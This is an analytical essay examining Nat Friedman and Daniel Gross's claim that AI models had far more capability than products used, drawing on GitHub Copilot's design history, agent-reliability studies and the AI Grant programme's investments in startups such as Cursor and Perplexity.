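# Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's "capability overhang" argument about missing AI products

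## What Friedman and Gross claimed, and where they said it

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing AI models can do and what people get from them through products. In 2022 and 2023 the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross argued that this gap was already very large and persisted because too few people were building products on the models. Through AI Grant, their funding programme, they also paid founders to build the products they thought were missing.

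Friedman had started two software companies, Ximian and Xamarin, and joined Microsoft when it bought Xamarin in 2016. From 2018 to 2021 he ran GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. During that time GitHub built Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. Gross had led machine-learning work at Apple, where he was responsible for a yearly project covering all of the company's AI efforts. He described the job in *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI* (2024), the seventh conversation Ben Thompson had held with the two men since October 2022 for his newsletter, Stratechery. Microsoft, a partner in AI Grant, described Gross in 2022 as an early investor in Stripe, Coinbase and Figma.

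In 2022, a large language model was a powerful component for product builders, but it came without instructions. Laboratories such as OpenAI trained these models on text from across the internet to continue any passage a user supplied. Since many tasks can be done by continuing a text, one model could draft an email, answer a question or finish a line of code, though it often made mistakes. Builders sent requests to the model from their own programs through an API, and OpenAI charged by usage.

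Friedman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's GPT-3 "really blew my mind" in May 2020, and that he knew GitHub had to build something with it but didn't know what. Almost three years later, he had early access to its successor, GPT-4, and again wasn't sure what to do with it. An acquaintance had told him the night before the interview that GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3 at Korean and Japanese. He compared a freshly trained model to crude oil. He thought people did not learn how good GPT-3 was until OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions and released it as ChatGPT.

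### Other overhangs

Friedman used the word "overhang" for more than one thing. In his March 2023 conversation with Patel, he began with a compute overhang, meaning computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses to train or run AI models. He guessed that labs trained the biggest models on perhaps 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of this work, while the world had millions. A capability overhang is different, because a lab can double its stock of chips without giving anyone a new use for its existing models, and a founder can build a useful product on an old model without training anything.

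He then named a "capability and technique overhang", partly meaning that researchers had many good ideas they had not yet combined. The definition above leaves out this research backlog. He turned to products next, saying that many capabilities were still in the hands of the labs and had not reached "the tinkerers of the world".

Writers on AI safety had for years used "overhang" to mean something more alarming. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page on AI forecasting, uses the term for a situation in which the hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody writes the software. Many such systems could then exist as soon as one did. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* entry is about new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. If human-level AI needed only a small fraction of the available hardware, people could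 copy it onto a huge number of machines, and the entry raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

Both usages describe something useful that can't be fully used until a missing piece arrives. In the safety case, the missing piece is a single program, which can spread in days, so the overhang is used up all at once. Friedman was waiting for thousands of separate products, each of which somebody has to think of, build and get people to use, so his overhang shrinks slowly. Nothing in his statements suggests he feared a sudden jump.

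### The statements in order

The earliest text is by both men and appears on the site of AI Grant, which they started in 2017 to make small grants for research and relaunched in 2022. They explained the change by saying that research had become abundant, but "UX and product innovation is just getting started" (UX is user experience). In a section dated August 2022, they set out their hunches about AI-native products, which are designed around what a model can do rather than having an AI feature added later. They suggested copilots for customer support, law and sales, and thought it "odd that people aren't trying more of these". They wrote that most existing products ran the model once with a little work on the prompt, and they expected the best new ones to be more than simple wrappers, which add little to another company's model. They also asked how many of the tasks that people sell on the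 freelance marketplace Upwork, about $3 billion worth a year, a large model could do.

That October, Friedman gave a talk with Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI. The summary in Scale Events' *Nat Friedman* (2022) includes the lines: "Some people think that the model is the product. It is not."

The phrase "capability overhang" comes from Friedman, in the first Stratechery interview, also in October 2022. Thompson reprinted the passage the following March in Stratechery's *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company*. Friedman had left GitHub expecting an immediate wave of people building on the models, "and then there kind of wasn't". He said researchers had "just raced ahead", while entrepreneurs had only begun to ask what they could now build. "I think we actually have a shortage," he said. He put part of the blame on a generation of AI startups that had copied OpenAI, which was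 something between a startup and a research lab, and had pursued publications and citations instead of customers. He also thought products would help research by testing it. If AI really was learning to reason, for example, Copilot would eventually write nearly all of its users' code.

ChatGPT came out a month later and had over 100 million users within weeks. Friedman said it exposed abilities that GPT-3 had held all along, as one would expect from a capability overhang. But it also complicates the argument, because it came from OpenAI, the lab whose imitators he had blamed for the lack of products, and OpenAI had not planned a hit. Friedman told Patel he thought the company had expected GPT-4 to be its big announcement, and Patel recalled OpenAI's press staff describing the coming ChatGPT release to him as minor.

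Friedman drew a general lesson from this in the same conversation. He argued that nobody knows what a model is good for until people try it, so progress runs "from hardware to researchers to tinkerers to products". In October he had complained that there were too few product people. Now he described a stage between research and products, in which people play with a model before anybody knows what the product is. He was also more cheerful, saying "I think we finally have people building the products".

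Later that month he made his most specific claim, in another Stratechery interview. Brayden Haws (2025), in *AI Opportunity*, quotes him as saying that even if researchers stopped right there, "it would take us something like five or ten years to digest" what GPT-4 and the other leading models could do into products. Counting from March 2023, that would be between 2028 and 2033. But researchers did not stop, so no calendar date can confirm or refute the claim. It works better as an estimate of the overhang's size, measured in years of product work. It is also consistent with what he had told Patel, since builders can arrive long before their products are ready.

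In June 2024 Thompson told Friedman and Gross that the series had begun with a complaint that nobody was building products, and that this still almost felt true. Friedman agreed. He said people in the field argued over whether computing power, new algorithms or data set the pace of AI, but he thought "UI [user interface] and products" limited "felt progress." He said there was "still a massive capability overhang" and found it shocking how little had happened.

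Near the end of that interview, Gross said that if all AI progress stopped that day, people could still make valuable products, because there was "a lot of latent economic value" in what the models could already do. He added that he did not want progress to stop. Friedman agreed "a hundred percent". Gross also said that the three of them could sit there and think up five billion-dollar companies that did not exist, and that he did not know why nobody was creating them. Haws quotes him as also saying in the series that no one had spent time making the models "wonderful and fun in a Pixar way". Gross shares the AI Grant text with Friedman, and the other statements above are Friedman's.

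### The argument as premises

Neither man set the case out formally, but it comes down to this:

1. Existing models have abilities that people would find useful.
2. Few products make use of them.
3. The main cause is a shortage of people who are good at building products and are working on this.
4. So investors should fund product founders now, without waiting for better models.

Friedman and Gross supported the claim about abilities in their 2022 announcement, which Apideck's *AI Grant* reproduces in part, by citing Copilot, the image generator Midjourney, and the writing tool Jasper as new products that had reached millions of users very quickly. The success of these three products made it reasonable to suspect that the models had other abilities still unused.

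Friedman and Gross gave much less evidence for their claim that few products existed. They reported what they saw as investors looking for companies to back, and Thompson, who agreed with them, warned his readers that the two might hold stakes in companies they discussed. They didn't count products. The closest they came was in June 2024, when Friedman estimated that dozens of AI startups, but fewer than a hundred that he knew of, were making more than $50 million. They also gave no standard for how many products a technology of that age should have, so whether that is few depends on what one expected.

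An obvious objection is that if useful abilities were there for anyone to exploit, someone would already have made money from them. Friedman's answer is that the world is much less efficient than people assume. He told Patel about asking traders at a very successful hedge fund what would happen if their best trader spent ten minutes a month describing strategies that were already thirty days old. They expected to lose about 80% of their profits. This shows that valuable secrets can stay hidden, but OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 to anyone who would pay. The AI case needs a stranger kind of opportunity, one in plain view that few people take. Friedman believes those exist too, and he likes the example of wheeled suitcases, because travellers went on carrying their luggage through airports long after the wheel was invented.

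His explanation of the cause shifted. In October 2022 he described a shortage of founders, made worse by startups that wanted to be labs. By June 2024 he had concluded that "it just takes longer". He still thought the first founders had been researchers with little interest in products, and that the best entrepreneurs had been busy elsewhere. But he also described an industry-wide search for things that work, which takes time whoever does it. This matters for the advice to investors because money can fix a shortage of founders fairly directly. If the delay comes from trial and error, more founders still help, since they can try more things at once, but some of the delay remains.

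The advice to back startups also assumes that they will build the products before incumbents, the established companies that already have users, data and money. On the AI Grant site, Friedman and Gross conceded that incumbents might well add a simple AI feature to an existing tool, but held that "big companies are not good at inventing new products". Seven months later, Friedman told Patel that incumbents had become smarter. He said their leaders had read Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*, a book on how newcomers with cheap products overturn established firms, and were adopting AI aggressively, whereas earlier generations had laughed at the web and the iPhone. Both remarks can be true, but the second implies that backing startups is riskier than the 2022 text suggests.

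### A weak and a strong version

The weak version of the argument is that models had useful abilities that no product used. Gross claims only this much in his remark about latent economic value. A few examples of valuable products built on models that had already been available for some time would be enough to establish it.

The strong version of the argument is that a lack of product work limited AI's usefulness more than model quality did. Friedman came close to saying this in June 2024, when he named products, rather than computing power, algorithms or data, as the limit on how much progress people felt. The five-or-ten-years claim is weaker, because GPT-4 could have had ten years of product work left in it even if a better model would have done more for users in any one of those years.

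Some of what Friedman told Patel counts against the strong version. He said the share of Upwork jobs that GPT-4 could do by itself was "extremely low right now", which answers the question from the August 2022 text and points to a limit in the model. He also said that the percentage of users' code written by Copilot had risen from the low 20s at launch to more than half, and he credited both better models and better prompting. The increase alone doesn't show which mattered more. To find out, one would have to compare the gain from improving the product while keeping the same model with the gain from changing the model while keeping the same product.

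## What separates a capable model from a usable product

Friedman's belief that the models had unused abilities came largely from building Copilot. His team at GitHub tried one interface after another, and most of them failed despite impressive demonstrations. Copilot's history is therefore a rough test of how much a better interface can improve a product, though OpenAI also kept improving the models while the team worked.

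### From chatbot to grey text

Friedman told Patel that autocomplete now seems the "trivially obvious" way to use a model that continues text, but GitHub began with a chatbot that answered programming questions. He loved about 25% of its answers, and the other 75% were useless and wrong.

The team then had the model write whole functions, blocks of code that each do one job, inside the programmer's editor, but that wasn't satisfying either. The programmer had to press a key, wait, and read three versions of the same function. Usually none was good, or the programmer couldn't tell which to pick. Friedman thinks the team offered a choice partly because it hoped to use people's picks to improve the model. Short completions in a drop-down list, like the ones editors already used to suggest names, worked better, but the list had no room for long suggestions.

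According to GitHub's *How to build an enterprise LLM application* (2023), the tool at one stage generated ten suggestions and displayed them all at once. This cost money and pulled programmers out of their work into "an evaluation mindset", even though most people took the first suggestion anyway.

The version of Copilot that worked showed a single suggestion in grey text after the cursor without waiting for a request, as Gmail already did for email. The programmer pressed Tab to accept the text or kept typing to ignore it. An engineer on the team worked out how to set the suggestion's length from the cursor's position in the structure of the program. At the start of a block Copilot proposed the whole block, and anywhere else it finished the line. The team also needed a model small enough to respond quickly but big enough to be accurate. Friedman said the typical new user loved Copilot and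 kept using it only once all these pieces were in place.

This took four or five months of trials. More than 60% of the people who installed the tool were still using it 30 days later, which Friedman considered very high for a first version of something so intrusive. He also said that "40 something percent" had turned it off, so retention was probably close to 60%. These early users were GitHub's own engineers, who may have been more patient with it than outside users.

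The interviews give only loose dates for Copilot's development, and GitHub's later account is not much better. That account puts development at three years before the public launch, but GPT-3, which prompted the project, only appeared in mid-2020. GitHub (2021) announced a limited technical preview on 29 June 2021. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) quoted Friedman that day as saying that GitHub and OpenAI had been building Copilot for a year. GitHub (2022) released it to all developers on 21 June 2022, for $10 a month, so the public launch came about two years after the start.

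### The cost of reading a wrong suggestion

A hypothetical calculation, in which only the 25% figure comes from Friedman, helps explain why the interface mattered so much. Suppose 25% of suggestions are right, each right one is worth B to the user, and reading any suggestion takes C in time and attention. The average suggestion is then worth 0.25B − C, so the tool is worth using only when B is more than 4C.

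If the user sees three suggestions, each right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58. That is more than double the chance with one suggestion, but reading all three takes 3C, so the threshold rises to 3C ÷ 0.58, or about 5.2C. In practice it would probably be higher, because one model's answers to the same request tend to share mistakes. If they were always right or wrong together, the threshold would be 12C. With independent suggestions, a user who stopped at the first right one would bring the threshold back to 4C, but that requires recognising it, which Copilot's testers often couldn't do.

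Grey text lowers C without changing the model, because the programmer is already looking at that spot on the screen and can dismiss a bad suggestion by continuing to type. If this cuts C to a quarter, a right suggestion only has to be worth more than the old C, rather than four times the old C. To reach the same threshold by improving the model alone, OpenAI would have had to make it right every time.

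Users also lose time waiting. Suppose a larger model is right 35% of the time, but the delay adds another C for the user. The threshold is then 2C ÷ 0.35, or about 5.7C, which is worse than the small model's 4C.

In hunches published on the AI Grant site in August 2022, Friedman and Gross noted that it is easy to design a great product for a model that makes no mistakes, and advised founders to "minimize the user cost of bad model output". They also pointed out that big models are slow and that "slow mistakes are annoying". They did not claim to know the best model size, and thought nobody yet fully understood how users would trade speed against intelligence.

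Usage data from the finished product fit this account, since people evidently put up with a tool whose suggestions they mostly reject. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study by GitHub staff, found that users accepted only 27% of the suggestions they saw. That is close to the failed chatbot's 25%, but the two figures measure different things, because people can accept wrong code and reject right code. When the researchers matched 2,047 survey answers to usage records, acceptance rate predicted how productive people felt better than any measure of how much accepted code survived, though the correlation was weak, at 0.24. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (2025) reported a 33% acceptance rate and a satisfaction score of 72% at a company with more than 400 developers.

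Programmers spend time checking the suggestions they reject, and some of those they accept. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), researchers recorded 21 programmers using Copilot and had them label what they were doing at each moment. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the session on average, more than any other activity, while waiting for them took 4.2%. Programmers also accepted some suggestions intending to check them later, and they went on to edit 53% of these, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Counting the later checks raised the average checking time for such code from about 3 seconds to 15. Grey text therefore lets programmers postpone some of the reading, and a count of accepted suggestions doesn't include the time this takes. The sample was small, and 11 of the 21 had never used Copilot before.

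### How much had the model changed?

Copilot ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code, rather than on the original model that had impressed Friedman in 2020. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) compared Codex with GPT-3 on HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model writes a short Python program from a description and researchers run it to see whether it works. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems and GPT-3 solved none.

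GPT-3 could produce some code, which is why people were excited, but OpenAI had to do more training before it could write working programs with any regularity. This counts against the premise that the abilities were already there. Even if the extra training was a modest step that brought out what GPT-3 had nearly learned, GitHub could ask OpenAI for new models, while a founder in 2020 who had only the public version of GPT-3 could not have closed the gap with a better interface.

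The model behind GitHub Copilot improved repeatedly. In GitHub's *Inside GitHub* (2023), engineers recalled that the first model solved about half of a set of test problems and that later ones solved more than 90%. OpenAI first supplied a model that wrote only Python, then one for JavaScript and one for many languages. Users noticed little difference after most updates, but the third version of Codex was noticeably better. Johan Rosenkilde, a GitHub researcher, was in a weekend programming contest when his Copilot switched to it, and he immediately noticed the improvement in F#, a less common language.

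GitHub also improved its suggestions without a new model. Early versions sometimes suggested Python in a file meant for another language, so the team put the file's name and location at the top of the text sent to the model. This usually revealed the language and often hinted at what the code was for. The team then added similar passages from other files the programmer had open, which raised the acceptance rate by 5%. GitHub did not publish a comparable figure for changing the model.

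Two of GitHub's shelved ideas do seem to have been limited by the model. The team tried generating entire commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save together, but the models of the time couldn't do it well enough. It also put the chatbot aside because people expected better answers than the model could give. GitHub returned to chat after ChatGPT came out, when the models had improved and users had become familiar with chatbots. The basic idea had been available since 2020, but nobody at GitHub had found an interface that made up for the wrong answers.

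### natbot

Friedman himself wrote a more direct counterexample, natbot, a small program that let a language model operate a web browser. Simon Willison (2022), a programmer who blogs about such tools, wrote that natbot opened a browser and passed GPT-3 a text description of each page, while the user gave instructions in a chat. Friedman told Stratechery in June 2024 that he had built it three years earlier, but Willison's post is from 30 September 2022, the day natbot began to circulate.

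When Friedman got early access to GPT-4, he plugged it into natbot and expected a large improvement, because GPT-4 was evidently much better in general, but natbot improved only a little. He concluded that the training data contained too few examples of browsing and taking actions, and that a model needs many good examples of any task it is meant to do. In March 2023 he estimated that there were years of products still to be built with GPT-4, but if he was right about the training data, a good web assistant was not yet one of them.

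His explanation isn't the only possible one. The *natbot* page on GitHub lists ideas for improvement, including a better prompt, a better way of turning pages into text and the ability to use several tabs. All of that is product work. A crude description of the page could have held GPT-4 back as it did GPT-3, and Friedman gave no success rates for either model. The weak version of his argument holds either way, but the episode shows that a model's general intelligence was a poor guide to how well it would do a particular task.

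### When nobody checks the output

The broader objection is that a model can have an ability and still be too unreliable to sell. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) made this case in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, two months after Friedman said there was still a massive overhang. They agreed with him that the labs had neglected products, and noted that OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT. But they thought developers had badly underestimated how far a demonstration is from a reliable product. For example, they argued, a travel agent that books the right destination 90% of the time is capable of the task but not reliable at it, and the methods that got a system to 90% probably won't get it to 100%.

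The traveller in the earlier illustration now reads nothing, so the loss from an unnoticed mistake replaces C. At 90% accuracy, the agent is worth using only if that loss is less than nine times the value of a correct booking. Few people would accept that risk with a family holiday to save half an hour.

Narayanan and Kapoor also listed cost as a barrier, even though the price of a given level of ability had fallen more than a hundredfold in 18 months, because developers can improve accuracy by running a model many times, which adds to the expense. This works best when something other than the user can pick out the right answer. Programmers can often run tests on code, but no such test exists for whether someone will like a hotel. If the tests on code caught every error, three independent attempts, each with a 25% chance of being right, would yield a right answer 58% of the time. The user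 would never read a wrong one, and the only remaining expense would be computing.

GitHub's *A guide to designing and shipping AI developer tools* (2023) had already given the natural reply, that builders needn't wait for better models because they can design around the faults of current ones. This is convincing for tasks where people can judge a result much faster than they could produce it and can ignore a bad one without harm, such as code suggestions and draft emails. Pictures also qualify because each takes only a glance to judge, so AI Grant's idea of an interface for sifting through 100 variants makes sense for images, even though three versions of a function were too many. Terminal commands are harder, because they can take effect at once and the user may not understand them. GitHub therefore added a plain explanation of each command for the user to check first.

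The reply is much weaker for bookings, refunds and anything else that people want to hand over completely. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that an assistant must let the user step in before an expensive error, but not interrupt so often that it becomes a nuisance. Friedman saw the same difficulty in Apple's plans for an assistant that would act inside apps. He said in the June 2024 interview that models had mostly proved good at generating things, and that nobody had shown them using tools as reliably as Apple would need.

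Newer models have not removed the problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the tools fail. Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones.

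Part of that score measures whether a model gets the same result each time. For a task that the model solves in a fraction p of its runs, the formula is (2p − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The measure is deliberately separate from accuracy, because a company can give a person the tasks that the model always fails but can't plan that way for tasks it fails at random.

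A product could also hand over the doubtful cases if the model could identify them. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than before. But on the general tasks, the newer models were no better than older ones at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some recent models were worse. The newest models broke fewer rules in customer service, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

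The researchers argue that human review allowed coding assistants to spread despite their errors, and that a system working alone has no such check. This supports Friedman's account of Copilot but limits how far it generalises, because a similar interface can't compensate for errors in a product whose selling point is that nobody has to review its work. Their experiment doesn't show how much product work could add, because they ran each set of tasks with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They acknowledge that a different scaffold could produce quite different results.

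## The shortage of founders and the AI Grant programme

Model errors explain some of the missing products, but in October 2022 Friedman mostly blamed a shortage of founders and AI startups' habit of putting citations before customers.

If Friedman was right, more builders should have helped, and they arrived almost at once. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Thompson wrote in Stratechery that there was no longer any shortage of people paying attention to products. Yet in June 2024 Friedman still called the overhang massive. GPT-4 had come out in the meantime and given builders more to work with, so this is an imperfect test. But fifteen months of intense interest didn't close the gap, so products were probably also held back by something that takes longer to fix than a shortage of founders.

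### Rival explanations

In April 2022, six months before Friedman's interview, a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked why deep learning, the technique behind these models, had produced so little obvious economic value. The contributor had expected tools that summarised papers and laws on demand, brainstorming partners for writers and much better web search. The contributor listed several possible reasons: the research wasn't ready for products, the models cost too much to run, turning research into a popular product takes a long time, regulation got in the way, or companies were holding back. A lack of founders wasn't on the list, though one commenter said that the few people who knew enough about machine learning were busy with research or very well-paid jobs.

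Gwern Branwen, a prolific writer on AI, denied that the value was missing. He pointed out that deep learning already helped to run phone cameras, face recognition, speech transcription, translation and advertising, and that users seldom noticed such improvements. Another participant objected that in several of these cases deep learning was a small part of a system that would have worked nearly as well without it. Branwen accepted that it was still fair to ask why there were so few completely new kinds of product. His denial therefore does little to weaken Friedman's argument, which was about new products, but it does show that counting new products misses much of what people get from a technology.

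Branwen's history of Google Translate is harder for Friedman to answer. Google's researchers had a far better translation system for some time before the public got it, because it was too expensive to run as a free service. Google released the system once it had its own chips to run it on. Branwen called the wait an "overhang". A startup could hardly have filled the gap by charging for translation, since customers had a free alternative that Google could improve at any time.

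He also blamed companies' caution. OpenAI did not let people generate faces with its image model DALL-E 2, and Google had impressive language models that outsiders could not use. He had heard that researchers were leaving large companies because it was easier to rebuild a model at a startup than to get permission to release one. Founders could partly solve this problem, but they had to recreate the model before building the product.

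The case for slow conversion came partly from a LessWrong developer, who described a small missing feature on the site. It would have taken about a day to write and a week to review, but after a couple of years nobody had done it because other work always seemed more important. Regulation looks like the weakest explanation, at least for general-purpose assistants, since OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year without needing any change in the law.

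### Why an incumbent might leave the work to a startup

AI Grant gave founders several reasons to think that large companies would miss good ideas. A new product might look like a toy at first, or serve only a small niche. It might fall between the responsibilities of two vice-presidents, or threaten the company's reputation. Incumbents, unlike startups, could also get by without a great product.

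These are reasons to expect delay, but a large company can overcome them, as Microsoft-owned GitHub did when it built Copilot. Friedman and Gross themselves joined Meta in 2025. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, recorded in 2026, Friedman still said that organisations decay until they prevent progress, because of local incentives rather than anyone's fault. But he thought a determined leader could get a large company to test ideas on users within days, and said his teams at Meta were doing so. Gross added that fear about safety had begun to limit the use of AI in large businesses. More founders would remove that obstacle only if they built products that those businesses trusted.

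### From research grants to startup investments

AI Grant began with much smaller sums. Gross, posting as danicgross, described it in *Show HN*, a 2018 post on the forum Hacker News, as a non-profit research lab that had given over $100,000 to 30 teams. Each new recipient would get $2,500 in cash and $20,000 in Google computing credits, and applying would take less than an hour. AI Grant's list of early projects includes a neural network that made puns and another meant to detect child abuse in X-rays. Aidan Gomez, who later co-founded the AI company Cohere, got a grant for work on breaking ciphers.

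By its own count, the programme supported 36 people in this way. When Friedman and Gross relaunched it in 2022, they replaced grants with investments of $250,000, a hundred times the 2018 cash award. They put $10 million into the programme. The first batch had 26 companies, which at $250,000 each comes to $6.5 million.

The 2023 terms also included $350,000 in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 in credits each from OpenAI, Cohere and AssemblyAI. Including smaller offers, credits with a stated value totaled $537,000, more than twice the cash. Founders also met advisers such as Patrick Collison of Stripe and Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, at a short summit in San Francisco.

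The programme asked for no credentials and accepted single founders, people without a company and startups that had already raised money. Demos were "a big plus" because they showed whether an applicant cared about the user's experience. The organisers wanted people who understood that a new product is "1% idea and 99% iteration". If good product builders were scarce among AI researchers, it made sense to ignore research records and look at what applicants had made.

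### How the investment converts

AI Grant invested through a SAFE, a contract in which an investor pays now and receives shares when the startup next sells shares at a fixed price. A SAFE usually caps the valuation at which the investment converts into shares, so the early investor gets cheaper shares if the company is worth more than the cap by then. AI Grant's SAFE had no cap or discount, so on its own it would convert at the same price later investors paid.

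If the startup later sold another investor a SAFE with better terms, a most-favoured-nation clause let AI Grant adopt those terms.

Suppose a startup takes AI Grant's $250,000 and then sells someone else a SAFE with a $10 million cap. New investors later value the company at $40 million and put in $10 million, making it worth $50 million. Without the clause, AI Grant's share before the new investment is $250,000 ÷ $40 million, or 0.625%. The new shares dilute this to 0.5%, which is worth the original $250,000. If AI Grant adopts the cap, and the cap counts all the converted SAFEs, as is common, its share is $250,000 ÷ $10 million, or 2.5%. The new shares dilute this to 2%, which is worth $1 million.

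If the startup goes straight to the $40 million round without selling a capped SAFE, the clause has no effect. AI Grant then takes the risk of investing early without getting a lower price. The terms were good for founders, who also didn't have to negotiate a valuation for a company that might have had only a demo.

### What founders were told to build

The hunches that Friedman and Gross published in August 2022 went beyond copilots for support, law and sales. They imagined a tool that would answer a question with "a custom article with citations", and being able to search the web, a company's files and one's own belongings in the same way. For creative work, they wanted tools that generated many variants for people to sift and remix. They also wanted tools that turned a one-line idea into a plot, a script, a storyboard and finally a video, and they suggested interactive books and characters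 for games.

Friedman and Gross wrote that chatbots were "uncool right now because so many bad ones have been made", but that large language models might make great ones possible. ChatGPT proved them right three months later, though the company that benefited most was an AI lab.

The first batch followed some of these suggestions more than others. At least eight of the 26 companies made or edited pictures, video or 3D objects, including Lexica, Recraft and Pixelcut. Perplexity answered questions using web sources, Samaya AI built a search tool for financial firms, and Circle Labs made chatbot friends for the messaging service Discord. None of the one-line descriptions mentions law or sales, although the organisers had suggested copilots for both. Four companies, including Replicate and Chroma, sold components to other developers.

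### The Andromeda cluster

Friedman and Gross soon spent far more on chips than on AI Grant. According to Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs*, their investment firm, NFDG, committed over $100 million to a computing cluster called Andromeda, which had more than 4,000 GPUs by early 2024. Startups in their portfolio could rent chips for short training runs instead of signing multi-year contracts. The voice company ElevenLabs and the video company Pika both used it.

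A founder who needs thousands of GPUs for a training run is making a new model, or at least substantially changing an old one, which does not fit well with the idea that existing models were enough. The argument fits text products better, since founders could already build on GPT-3.

Andromeda also found the kind of compute overhang Friedman had described to Patel. Its staff phoned telecom companies and cryptocurrency miners looking for spare chips, and Wil Moushey, who runs Andromeda, said the conventional belief that no capacity was available "was actually wrong". Andromeda has since become a separate company, valued at $1.5 billion, with annualised revenue above $100 million in 2025. Friedman and Gross no longer have an active role.

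### Cursor

Cursor, a code editor built around AI, has been the biggest success of the first batch. Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026) told its history in *Cursor + SpaceXAI* from the viewpoint of an investor, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their praise therefore needs discounting, but the basic sequence of events is still useful. The founders first tried an email program and a design tool for mechanical engineers because they thought other people already had AI coding covered. They went back to coding because no existing tool satisfied them.

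This partly supports Friedman. Four capable founders avoided a market because it looked crowded, even though Copilot had only recently launched, and that market became enormous. The case resembles his example of the wheeled suitcase. But the problem was that the founders were mistaken about the market, and recruiting more founders with the same belief would not have helped.

Cursor's launch post on Hacker News in early 2023 got 11 comments, and the editor remained a niche tool for much of that year. It began growing quickly in 2024 and, according to the investors, reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue faster than any earlier software company. They credit an excellent product and models that were getting better at code. As with Copilot, the product and the models improved together, but a good product evidently wasn't enough with the models of early 2023.

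Wang and colleagues wrote that developers needed someone to "bridge the gap" between the models' abilities and their needs, and that Cursor was the best product for this, "For a moment, anyway." By the end of 2025, the labs' own coding agents were threatening Cursor. The company responded by training its own models, starting from openly available ones, and soon ran short of computing power.

In April 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI lab, obtained the right to buy Cursor. Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026) reported that SpaceX could instead pay $10 billion to work with it. Wang and colleagues broke that sum down into $1.5 billion in cash and $8.5 billion in computing, which suggests that Cursor mainly lacked computing power. The $60 billion purchase, paid entirely in shares, took effect on 14 August.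 *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) described Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as a wholly owned SpaceX subsidiary. Cursor, which started as a product built on other companies' models, was now part of a company that trained its own.

### Perplexity

Perplexity built almost exactly what AI Grant had suggested, a search engine that answers questions and cites web pages. Its founders are a partial exception to Friedman's account of researchers who neglected products. According to Huxiu's *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026), chief executive Aravind Srinivas had been a research scientist at OpenAI, and another founder came from Meta's AI group. Despite this background, they used other companies' models and concentrated on search.

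Sales came slowly at first. Sacra's *Perplexity*, an analyst's profile, estimates annualised revenue of $7 million at the end of 2023, $63 million a year later and $232 million at the end of 2025. Eastmoney's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026) reported that Srinivas said in November 2026 that the figure had just passed $1 billion. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, so Perplexity may not have collected $1 billion in any twelve months.

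More than three-quarters of that revenue arrived in 2026. In February Perplexity launched Computer, an agent that carries out tasks for users, and Sacra credits it, alongside search subscriptions, with much of the new growth. The search idea of 2022 did become a real business, which supports the weak version of the overhang argument, but that business was fairly small until Perplexity added a product that depended on much more capable models.

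The original idea was also easy to copy. Asplund wrote in *Perplexity at $148M/year* (2025) that every model lab now offered search with citations. Perplexity, which started close to being a wrapper, is in the uncomfortable position of buying models from OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with both.

Perplexity remains private. Its last completed funding round valued it at $20 billion, and in August 2026 Huxiu, citing The Information, reported that Nvidia was discussing an investment at a valuation of more than $30 billion. In June, Srinivas planned to take the company public in 2028 (The Straits Times, *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports*, 2026). By November, he thought 2027 was possible (Dobler, *Srinivas*, 2026).

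### Timing, access and selection

Two huge successes among 26 companies could make the programme very profitable even if the other 24 failed. Huxiu reports that Perplexity was valued at $150 million in its first funding round. If AI Grant's $250,000 had converted at that price, it would have bought about 0.17% of the company, worth about $33 million at the $20 billion valuation. Later rounds would have diluted the stake, but even half of it would be worth more than the $10 million that Friedman and Gross put into AI Grant. The programme's profit is therefore a poor measure of how many founders found a useful ability that others had missed.

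Upstarts Media also lists Pika, Browserbase and Granola among AI Grant's notable companies, none of which was in the first batch. A list of notable companies leaves out the failures, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate either.

Friedman and Gross deserve credit for the timing of their call for AI products, which they made in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT made the opportunity obvious. Patrick Collison said in the Stripe conversation that the call "was a good idea", though he had advised the programme and so was not a neutral judge. But ChatGPT then brought users and investors to the whole field, so AI startups from 2022 would probably have done unusually well whether or not a shortage of founders had caused the earlier delay.

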